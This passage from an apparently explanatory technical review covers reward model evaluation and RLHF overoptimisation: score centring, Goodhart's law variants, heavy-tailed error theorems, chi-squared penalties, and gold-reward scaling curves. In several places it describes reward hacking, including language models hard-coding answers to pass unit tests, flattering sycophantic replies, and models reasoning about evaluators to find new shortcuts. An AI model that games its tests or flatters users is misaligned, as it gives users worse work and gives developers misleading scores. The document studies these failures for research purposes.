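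A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other because each prompt's scores can include an arbitrary offset. Suppose one prompt has answers of quality 1 and 2, another has answers of quality 3 and 4, and a developer keeps the two highest-scoring answers. If the scores equal the qualities, the developer keeps both answers to the second prompt, with an average quality of 3.5. If an offset adds 4 to the first prompt's scores, its answers score 5 and 6, and the developer keeps those instead, with an average quality of 1.5. The offset makes no difference to someone who only wants the best answer to each prompt, because the better answer still has the higher score.

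One possible remedy is *centring*, or subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. In the example, the scores become −0.5 and 0.5 for both prompts, so the developer keeps the better answer to each, with an average quality of 3. That is better than 1.5, but it falls short of 3.5 because centring removes real differences between prompts as well as arbitrary ones.

Large offsets are at least possible in real reward models. On a related dataset, HelpSteer2, between 34% and 64% of the variance in six models' scores came from differences between prompts rather than between answers to the same prompt. For human ratings of those answers, the share was close to zero. On HelpSteer, the share was 45% to 65% for 18 scorers and 26% for the human ratings. This comparison is less clear because only one annotator rated each answer, and random error lowers the human share. Corrections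 for this error give a human share of 32% to 55%.

Even so, centring made the selection worse. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted the average score of twelve separately generated answers to each prompt, the average human rating of the selected answers fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six main reward models. The largest fall was for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which is also among the strongest models on RMGAP. The average rating of its selected answers fell from about 3.27 to about 2.94, not much better than the 2.83 expected from random choice. Centring replaced half of its selected answers, which averaged 3.31, with answers that averaged 2.65.

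Centring did harm because some HelpSteer prompts had better answers than others, and the raw scores partly reflected this. It also lowered scores by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models on a test of whether answers followed checkable instructions. On a test of news summaries, centring reduced the key content in the selected summaries for five of the six models, although not all of these differences were statistically clear. It made no detectable difference for the sixth, ArmoRM.

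The raw scores were far from ideal, though. Dividing the places among prompts better, without changing each model's ranking within prompts, could have raised the average rating by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect ranking within prompts would have added only another 0.035 to 0.055 points. No real method could achieve all of these gains, because the calculation treats random errors in the ratings as true quality, but the results suggest that comparisons across prompts are the larger problem. Prompt length is one likely source of distortion. On HelpSteer2, all 17 reward models tested scored answers to longer prompts lower on average, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while the human ratings showed no clear difference.

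Absolute thresholds also failed to transfer between datasets. For five of the six models, a cut-off that kept 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer kept between 46% and 60% of those in HelpSteer2. A company that only shows answers above a fixed score could therefore start rejecting many more or far fewer answers when its users' requests change. Models' average scores have the same weakness, so they need correcting if the models answered different mixes of requests.

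It remains unclear how much any of this affects a model trained on the selected data. The researchers found no difference between a language model trained on data selected with raw scores and one trained on data selected with centred scores. But both models won only about half of their comparisons with the model they were trained from, so the test could hardly have detected a difference.

### Whether accuracy predicts the results of training

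Developers commonly choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) questions this practice because it is unclear whether that accuracy predicts how well a language model trained with the reward model will perform. Testing whether it does is expensive because it requires training and evaluating a language model for each reward model.

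*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested nine reward models by using each to train a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The researchers paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with another chosen at random, then trained the copy on these pairs with DPO. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on answers from the nine trained models and three unmodified ones.

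Among the measures the team tried, a reward model's accuracy on earlier Arena votes best predicted how the trained models fared. The paper reports a correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall. With only nine models, a rough 95% interval for such a correlation runs from 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures tends to inflate it. Scores on RewardBench, then the standard test, correlated negatively with the results. A reward model's accuracy on individual pairs helped predict the results, but its ability to reproduce the overall ranking of 20 chatbots predicted almost nothing.

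The differences in outcome were small. On the Arena's usual scale, the best of the nine models would beat the original Llama in about 55% of comparisons, and four of the nine scored slightly below it. A reward model that predicts Arena visitors' choices can help produce answers that Arena visitors choose, but this evidence doesn't show that those answers leave them better off.

Razin and colleagues argue that accuracy alone cannot identify a good reward model, because it ignores how far apart the scores are. They measure this spread with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores over the answers a policy currently gives to a prompt. Policy-gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning here, raises an answer's probability more the further its score is above the average. If every likely answer has nearly the same score, each step changes the policy very little, even when the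 ranking is perfect. The team proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 multiplies this minimum time by ten.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the variance without adding information, so the researchers put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They then compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing how they ranked answers. The compressed version had perfect accuracy when measured against ArmoRM, but Pythia-2.8B improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models. Across all the reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. A simple average of variance and accuracy (on both Pythia's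 and UltraFeedback's answers) had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

The negative correlation depends heavily on an artificial model with perfect accuracy and very low variance, and the paper notes that the relationship can change with the choice of reward models. The less accurate models also had their advantage early in training, and with longer training their gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes began to fall. Low accuracy limits how much the gold reward can improve, even when higher variance makes it improve faster.

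These results are compatible with those of Frick and colleagues, whose training method used the scores only to rank 16 answers. Compressing the scores would have produced the same training pairs, so low variance could not have slowed training. Best-of-$n$ sampling also depends only on the ranking, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. How much accuracy matters therefore depends on how the developer uses the scores.

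Reward model accuracy predicted performance least well in a study of personalised models, which try to match individual users' preferences. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, left the language model unchanged and steered its writing by adding a reward model's score to the language model's own probability for each possible next token. In one test, the system wrote titles for research abstracts and was scored on how many words its titles shared with the researchers' own. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, reward models whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced almost identical overlap scores, between 45.9 and 46.0. Showing the language model relevant examples of the user's earlier titles produced a higher score, 48.9.

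Across the methods tested, the rank correlation between accuracy and word overlap was slightly negative at every model size. But this is weak evidence about reward models in general. The models tested had learned to compare complete texts, while steering requires scoring unfinished ones, which is itself a distribution shift. The accuracy test may also have measured the wrong thing. Each comparison was between the real title and one that someone else had written for a similar abstract, and reward models with no information about the user got about 85% right, more than most of the personalised ones. They could presumably do this by matching the title to the abstract's subject, which reveals little about the author's style.

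The study also tested GenARM, a method that uses a reward model to steer a language model. The same reward model was then used to compare the steered titles with unsteered ones. It scored the steered titles higher almost 100% of the time, although they were slightly less similar to the titles the researchers had written.

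## Why can training a model to raise its score lower user welfare?

Steering or training a model with a score nearly always raises that score, as it did for the GenARM titles. The mathematics behind this rise also shows that user welfare often improves at first and can then fall, even though the scoring method, the raters and the users all stay the same.

### How training reweights answers

For a single prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the reference policy gives answer $y$, and let $L = 1/\lambda$ be the inverse of the penalty weight. In this notation, the optimal policy under the KL penalty from the first section is

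$$p_L(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{L r(y)}}{Z(L)}, \qquad Z(L) = \sum_y p_0(y)\, e^{L r(y)}$$

To see why $p_L$ is optimal, take logarithms and solve for the score, which gives $r(y) = \lambda \log(p_L(y)/p_0(y)) + \lambda \log Z(L)$. Substituting this into the training objective gives $\lambda \log Z(L) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_L)$ for any policy $p$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $p$ equals $p_L$, so no other policy does as well. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) calls this reweighting by its common name, an *exponential tilt*. A larger $L$ means a weaker penalty and more optimisation pressure.

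Now let $w(y)$ be the welfare that an answer gives the user. The derivative of $p_L(y)$ with respect to $L$ is $p_L(y)\,(r(y) - \mathbb{E}_L[r])$, where $\mathbb{E}_L$ is the average under the tilted policy. Multiplying by $w(y)$ and adding up over answers gives

$$\frac{d}{dL}\,\mathbb{E}_L[w] = \mathrm{Cov}_L(w, r)$$

Expected welfare therefore rises with $L$ when answers with higher scores tend to be better for users, and falls when they tend to be worse. If we replace welfare with the score, the right-hand side becomes the variance of the score, which is never negative, so the expected score never falls as $L$ increases.

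The covariance between score and welfare has to be positive under the current policy, not the one that produced the comparison data. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that an unwanted behaviour becomes more common at low enough optimisation pressure if it has a positive covariance with the score under the starting policy. Applied to welfare, the same theorem implies an initial gain when the covariance is positive, but not how far that gain will continue.

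### Three kinds of answers

Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways. Plain answers neither help nor harm the user, good ones solve the problem, and padded ones are long, confident and misleading.

| Answer | Starting probability | Score | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| Padded | 0.001 | 3 | −3 |

Under the starting policy, score and welfare have a correlation of 0.93. Applying the tilt gives the following averages.

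| $L$ | Share of padded answers | Mean score | Mean welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 8.8% | 1.07 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 43.5% | 1.84 | −0.77 |

At first, training mostly replaces plain answers with good ones. Welfare peaks at about 0.71 near $L = 1.3$, when only 2% of answers are padded, and drops below its starting value just after $L = 2$. The mean score rises throughout, so a developer who tracks only the score would not notice the decline in welfare.

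Making padded answers rarer initially would delay the problem only slightly. They become as common as good ones when $e^{2L} = 499$, at about $L = 3.1$. If they were ten times rarer at the start, this would happen at about $L = 4.3$. Dandapanthula and colleagues study a similar model in which an automated judge overrates rare bad answers. They point out that the judge looks well calibrated on samples from the starting model. In the example, 100 random answers from the starting model would include no padded ones about 90% of the time.

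Best-of-$n$ sampling behaves differently because it uses only the ranking of the scores. Shapira and colleagues show that it reweights each answer by a power of its rank among possible answers, so it doesn't matter whether the padded answer scores 3 or 1.1. Keeping the best of 16 answers gives a mean welfare of 0.94, higher than the tilt reaches at any $L$. But with 135 or more draws, mean welfare is below its starting value, and with 1,000 it is about −1.5.

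Real training only approximates the tilt. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparison data and exact optimisation, but a language model has limited capacity and shares its parameters across prompts, so training on one question can change the answers to another. Their idealised analysis is still useful because it shows that welfare can fall even when the training algorithm works correctly.

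### The forms of Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

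Regressional Goodhart occurs when a noisy measure is used to choose the best option, and the chosen option tends to be worse than its score suggests. Suppose an answer's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average. Best-of-$n$ sampling with a reward model trained on few comparisons is a typical case, since the winning answer's score is probably partly due to luck.

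Aouad and colleagues work out how much such selection can achieve. In their model, answers have independent, normally distributed qualities with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a policy chooses among them using $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$. The gain in average quality is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K, \log(1 + 2qM)\}}$$

where $q$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers, and the best of a limited number of normal draws is only so good. With 300,000 comparisons and $q = 1\%$, the ceiling is about 4.2 standard deviations, and any KL budget above 8.7 is wasted. Doubling the data raises the ceiling to only 4.3. In this model, noise limits the gain but gives no reason for welfare to fall below its starting value.

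Welfare can fall below that value in the *extremal* form, where the relation between score and quality holds for ordinary answers but fails for unusual ones. The padded answers are an example. The standard case in language models is near-nonsense text that a reward model scores highly. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained a language model on a small reward model's score and used a larger reward model's score as the gold reward. The gold reward fell from 16.4 to 9.2 when there was no penalty for moving away from the starting policy, though this is only an endpoint, not the full curve of score against quality.

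Causal Goodhart can occur without any unusual answers. Longer answers often win comparisons because they contain more useful information, so length predicts quality in the data. But a model can add words without adding information. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes length bias, in which reward models favour longer answers even when they are no more helpful. Collecting more comparisons of naturally written answers won't necessarily fix this, because length and information will still be correlated in them. To separate them, someone would have to vary the length while keeping the content the same.

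In the adversarial form, someone with a different goal exploits how the measure works. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the example of language models that write hard-coded solutions to pass unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a program's behavior. A program that stores the expected answers to ten tests passes all ten but may fail on the user's real inputs.

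This case may not always be adversarial, because training might have reinforced a shortcut that the model hit on by chance. However, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that large models can reason about how others evaluate them. This probably makes the problem harder to fix. Changing the tests may remove an accidental shortcut, but a model that can work out what the new tests check may find another.

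### When errors have light or heavy tails

How far a score can be optimised before it stops tracking user welfare depends partly on how often it is wildly wrong. Theorists often write the score as true quality plus an error. The error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds $x$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Power laws, where that chance might be $1/x^2$, have heavy tails, while normal and exponential distributions have light ones.

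Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when the error has a heavy tail. Suppose the error exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$. A policy can raise the average error by at least 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.01, by giving answers with errors above 10,000 once in every thousand answers. If it instead gives answers with errors above a million once in every 100,000 answers, the average error still rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is about 0.00015. With an exponential tail, where the chance of exceeding $x$ is $e^{-x}$, the divergence would be close to 10 in both cases.

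The heavy-tailed policy is almost identical to the starting model, so its average quality can stay about the same while its average score rises without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. The user does not get the expected improvement, but may be no worse off than before unless the rare answers are very harmful.

Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if quality and error are independent and light-tailed and quality has no upper limit. For example, when the distributions are normal, tilting them shifts their averages but leaves their variances and covariances unchanged. If the covariance between quality and score starts positive, it therefore stays positive, and average quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

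Real quality may have an upper limit. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models quality as spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score's error as independent of quality. If the error is exponentially distributed, choosing ever higher scores eventually stops improving quality but doesn't reduce it. If the error follows a power law, average quality rises at first and then falls back to the level of random choice.

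For the power-law case, they suggest that it can be counterproductive to keep a smaller share of candidates than $\sqrt{\rho^{-2} - 1}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and quality. At a correlation of 0.9, the smallest share is about the top half, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Keeping the best of 16 answers is roughly like keeping the top 6%, which would require a correlation of about 0.998. These figures depend on the assumed distributions and are not a general safety limit, but even a correlation that many researchers would be pleased with may support only mild selection.

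Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one, they scored 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat and found an approximately normal distribution. They then searched for high-scoring strings of tokens, and the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. But that string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. This is some evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those models, though a light-tailed score does not prove that the error is light-tailed, and newer reward models may differ.

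The results so far mostly assume that error is independent of quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. For example, a flattering reply that wrongly tells users they behaved well may have both low quality and a large positive error.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They first take a goal $G$ and an error $\xi$ that are jointly normal, with variances $a$ and $b$ and covariance $c$, and assume that the goal varies more than the error. Among answers whose score exceeds a high threshold $m$, the average goal is then approximately

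$$\frac{a + c}{a + b + 2c}\, m$$

The average goal keeps rising with the threshold $m$, so dependence between the goal and the error does not by itself make optimisation harmful. If the goal has variance 1 and the error has variance 0.5, the average goal is 67% of $m$ when the two are independent, 62% when their covariance is 0.3, and 78% when it is −0.3.

The correlation between score and goal among the selected answers still falls to zero, because those answers all have nearly the same score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart. A developer therefore can't conclude that selecting the highest-scoring answers was a mistake just because the score doesn't track the goal among them.

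In their other, much worse case, the goal has an exponential distribution with a minimum of zero, and the error has a power-law tail and tends to be largest when the goal is close to zero. Choosing higher scores then eventually selects large errors and drives the average goal down towards its minimum, which they call *strong* Goodhart. Surprisingly, the average goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, because a very large error is then plausible only if the goal is extremely close to zero.

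A score can correlate closely with the goal and still lower average quality when selection is strong enough. In a rough calculation from Majka and El-Mhamdi's formulas, if the error is at least 0.1 and exceeds $x$ with probability $(0.1/x)^3$, the correlation between score and goal is above 0.99. Average quality improves until selection keeps only about one candidate in 170,000, then declines, falling below its starting value at about one in six million. These levels correspond to KL divergences of about 12 and 16. Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse only this particular kind of heavy-tailed dependence, so the result shows that such a decline is possible but not that it is common.

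El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The score's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of quality, but its tail is heaviest where quality is worst. As selection for high scores becomes stricter, average quality falls without limit. Measuring the mean and variance of the errors, even separately for good and bad answers, would not reveal the risk of this decline.

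The three-answer example has no heavy tail, because its scores never exceed 3. Welfare still falls, because the error is zero for plain and good answers but 6 for padded ones. Kwa and colleagues note that bounding the score prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but a bound would not have helped in this example.

### What a known correlation can guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds even when a score's errors depend on quality. They call a score an *$r$-correlated proxy* if it has a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward under the starting policy. They define *reward hacking* as optimising such a proxy and getting a policy that earns less true reward than the starting policy. These definitions exclude scores that never tracked the goal and training that helps less than its designers hoped.

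For a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, write $\Delta R$ for the change in average true reward and $\Delta S$ for the change in average score. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$\frac{\Delta R}{\sigma_R} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta S}{\sigma_S} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations under the starting policy. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ is the average of $p(y)/p_0(y) - 1$ over the new policy's answers.

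The $\chi^2$ divergence appears because a correlation determines only the variance of the part of the score that is uncorrelated with the true reward. After standardising, the score equals $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1 - r^2}$ times a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1. The remainder's average under the new policy equals its covariance with $p(y)/p_0(y)$ under the old policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this covariance is at most the standard deviation of the ratio, which is $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. A bound based on KL divergence would require more information about the tails of the remainder.

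Applying the formula to the three-answer example gives the following results, with each change measured from the starting policy.

| $L$ | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Lower bound on change in welfare | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | +0.16 | +0.19 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 8.0 | +0.04 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 189 | −1.31 | −1.26 |

Between $L = 1$ and $L = 3$, the KL divergence becomes about 20 times larger and the chi-squared divergence more than 600 times larger. At $L = 3$, padded answers are 435 times as common as they were at the start. KL divergence uses the logarithm of that ratio, which is about 6, while chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so chi-squared divergence increases much more when a policy begins to favour answers that used to be rare.

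Laidlaw and colleagues recommend a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with a weight of $\sigma_S\sqrt{1 - r^2}$, so a more strongly correlated score needs a smaller penalty. In their language-model experiment, the best chi-squared penalty gave a median gold reward of 16.94 over five runs, compared with 16.81 for the best KL penalty and 16.37 for the starting policy. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is smaller than the standard deviation of the KL runs, 0.27, so it is weak evidence that switching penalties matters much for chatbots. Both penalties prevented the collapse to 9.16.

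The guarantee also requires knowing $r$, which is difficult when bad answers are rare. In the example, a developer who measured score and welfare for 100 answers would probably see no padded ones. Score and welfare would match exactly in that sample, so the estimated correlation would be 1 and the formula would set the penalty to zero. Using a gold model to estimate the correlation makes a larger sample practical, but the guarantee then applies only to the gold reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on their gold model because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

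Systems that act over many steps need a different kind of penalty. In a simulation of insulin treatment, a policy that gave only slightly less insulin at each step than the starting policy led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often policies reach each situation, not just what they do once there. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same.

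### Whether reward hacking is inevitable

Some theorists argue that no improvement to scores or penalties can remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls reward hacking "the inevitable consequence of optimization under information bottlenecks". An earlier theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues lends this view some support. They call a proxy *unhackable* if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem, when policies can vary continuously, a proxy is unhackable only if it is trivial or ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

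Unhackability is a very demanding standard, because a single harmful change makes a proxy hackable, even if training would never make that change. The three-answer score is hackable, although raising $L$ from 0 to 1 still helps users. Skalse and colleagues also proved that if there are only finitely many policies, then under a mild condition some imperfect but useful proxy is unhackable. A company choosing among five finished models has finitely many policies, but nothing guarantees that its own score is unhackable.

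Wang and Huang (2026) make the inevitability claim most explicitly in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapt Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's economic model, in which employees neglect tasks that their employer can't measure. Wang and Huang assume that an answer has several qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the AI system responds to the evaluation and has limited effort to divide among the qualities. They say no alignment researcher should deny these axioms.

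Their proof also assumes that the system acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of the qualities, where each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it, with diminishing returns. The weight on a measured quality combines its weight in the score with its true value, while the weight on an unmeasured quality is only a fraction of its true value. The system therefore puts less effort into unmeasured qualities than would be ideal, and total value is below the ideal.

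But training can fall short of the ideal and still leave users better off. Suppose clarity and accuracy are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation measures only clarity. If the system gives accuracy half the weight of clarity, it spends 80% of its effort on clarity and 20% on accuracy, for a total value of 1.34. An even split would give the ideal total of 1.41. If the starting model spent 95% of its effort on accuracy and its writing was almost unreadable, its total was only 1.20, so training has made users better off. Wang and Huang call this result reward hacking, but it is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

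Finite evaluation doesn't guarantee even this shortfall. Wang and Huang argue that a single score can't take every quality into account, because it carries only one dimension of feedback and leaves most qualities uncontrolled. But in their model, true value is also a single number, the weighted sum of the qualities. An evaluator that returned this number would lead the system to divide its effort ideally, even though nobody could recover the separate qualities from it. The shortfall arises when the score gives some qualities the wrong weight. Real scores almost certainly do this to some extent, but that depends on how good the evaluators are and doesn't follow from their output being finite.

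Several real systems may not fit the assumptions. A formal proof checker can verify everything that matters to a user who wants only a valid proof of a correctly stated theorem. Wang and Huang accept this exception but consider it unrealistic for general AI. Unit tests are a weaker exception because hard-coded solutions can pass them.

Qualities may also improve together instead of competing for effort. A model that checks its reasoning more carefully may become both more accurate and more coherent, so training it to raise a coherence score would also improve accuracy. Wang and Huang acknowledge that this reduces the neglect of unscored qualities, but argue that some remains unless the qualities are perfectly correlated. Limited effort also matters little when more effort would bring almost no benefit, as with spelling in models that already spell nearly perfectly.

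The assumption that a system responds to its evaluation fails when a developer applies a new score to a finished model and doesn't use the result to train it or to choose among models. The model's answers can't have adapted to that score, although the score may still be inaccurate. Lightly trained models do respond, but they may stop far short of the equilibrium that the proof describes.

Wang and Huang also argue that reward hacking must get worse as *agents*, systems that use tools such as web browsers and databases, gain more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, and each interacting pair adds at least one quality to evaluate. If spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the number of pairs, the share of qualities it covers approaches zero. But their first result compares a trained system only with the ideal, not with a system whose evaluation covers more or less,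 so it does not show that lower coverage makes reward hacking worse. The count also treats every interaction as a separate thing to check, although many matter very little to the user. Someone who asks an agent to book a train can check the date, price and destination on the ticket, however many pairs of tools the agent used to buy it.

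## How far do scores and quality diverge in training experiments?

Theory shows that quality can fall while a score rises, but not how soon this happens in practice or how much quality is lost. To find out, researchers have to measure both score and quality as optimisation pressure increases. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports an early experiment that used human judges to measure quality. As training moved a policy further from its starting model, people first liked its summaries more and then less. Under the strongest pressure, the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

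Later experiments mostly use a gold reward instead of human judges. The proxy reward usually rises more than the gold reward, which falls in some cases and levels off in others.

### The 2022 curves

Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate their InstructGPT gold model, using 90,000 comparisons in which the answer with the higher gold score always won. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy with best-of-$n$ sampling or reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.

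Two simple formulas fitted the gold reward $R$, measured from its starting value. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Broadly, $\alpha$ determines how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how quickly that improvement wears off. Setting the derivative of each formula to zero gives its peak.

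| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative | $\alpha - 2\beta d$ | $\alpha - \beta - \beta \log d$ |
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha / 2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times that at the peak | about 7.4 times that at the peak |

(One caption in the paper gives $\alpha/2\beta$ as the highest gold score for best-of-$n$, but that is the distance at which the peak occurs.)

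Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$. The gold reward then peaks at a KL divergence of 6.25, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. It falls back to its starting value at a divergence of 25, which would take roughly 200 billion answers per prompt. With coefficients like these, a developer who draws too many answers loses some of the gain but could hardly lose all of it.

The peak for reinforcement learning is very sensitive to $\beta$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the peak is at a divergence of about 20 and a gold reward of 1.8. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.3 moves it to a divergence of about 106 and a gold reward of 3.1. Gao and colleagues found that $\alpha$ was nearly the same for reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger reward models had a higher peak at a greater divergence.

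The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then drew up to 60,000 and found that it still predicted the gold reward well. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. The team picked it by trying several forms, and it can't be right near the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

More comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced its later decline, though the coefficients changed less regularly with data than with model size. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and repeating the same comparisons barely helped. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave an average prediction loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 expected from guessing. Four passes gave 0.684, whereas one pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

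A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, started with a higher gold reward than the smaller one and gained less. But its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to produce either the gain or the decline, so a divergence of 10 may be large for best-of-$n$ but small for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had about the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings.

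### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether three of these methods (DPO, IPO and SLiC) avoid the problem when summarising Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with the human-written ones in the dataset.

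With all three methods, the share of comparisons that the models won first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. With weak penalties, models often did best after seeing only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model began to decline almost immediately, while the largest one barely declined under IPO.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, but so did the best-of-$n$ formula, a parabola in $d$. The results are therefore good evidence for a hump but only weak evidence for its exact shape. The shape matters to a developer who has already passed the peak, because the two formulas give different rates of decline.

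These methods also have their own weakness, which is that they can favor answers nobody has rated. If the data contain two answers to a prompt and each wins once against the other, a policy that gives each answer a 50% chance fits the data perfectly. So does a policy that gives both the same tiny chance and almost always produces a third, unrated answer. Rafailov and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with a single comparison, and all three methods shifted probability to unrated sequences.

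Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, indicate how large the decline can be. They trained policies to write stories, with language models as judges. A 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, labelled the training data for smaller judges. The smaller judges then chose between pairs of stories the policy wrote during training, and DPO updated the policy on their choices.

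One of the smaller judges, with four billion parameters, generated reasoning before each verdict. The policy trained on its verdicts peaked at a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. If the ratings follow the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would beat the later version in about 85% of comparisons. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of the same judge was rated higher, at 542.

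A judge of the same size that gave only a verdict was less accurate on a fixed test, yet the policy trained with it peaked at 961. Verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven of eight matched settings. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge with different methods, so the experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference. The result still adds to the evidence that accuracy on a fixed test is a poor predictor of training results.

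### How far a policy may move for a given amount of data

A developer who trains on real preferences can't see the gold curve and needs another rule for when to stop. Aouad and colleagues derive one from the ceiling in the previous section, where the possible gain depends on the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. They advise increasing the budget in proportion to that logarithm. With ten times as many comparisons, the budget can grow by about 2.3 units, which for best-of-$n$ means sampling ten times as many answers per prompt.

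The rule gives how fast the budget should grow, but the budget's size depends on the share of all answers that are relevant to a prompt, which nobody knows. For 300,000 comparisons, the earlier limit of 8.7 assumes a share of 1% and corresponds to about 16,000 answers per prompt. At a share of 0.1%, the limit is 6.4, or about 1,600 answers per prompt.

To test the theory, the team trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For each proxy, they scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the number of draws at which the gold reward peaked. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a line in $M$.

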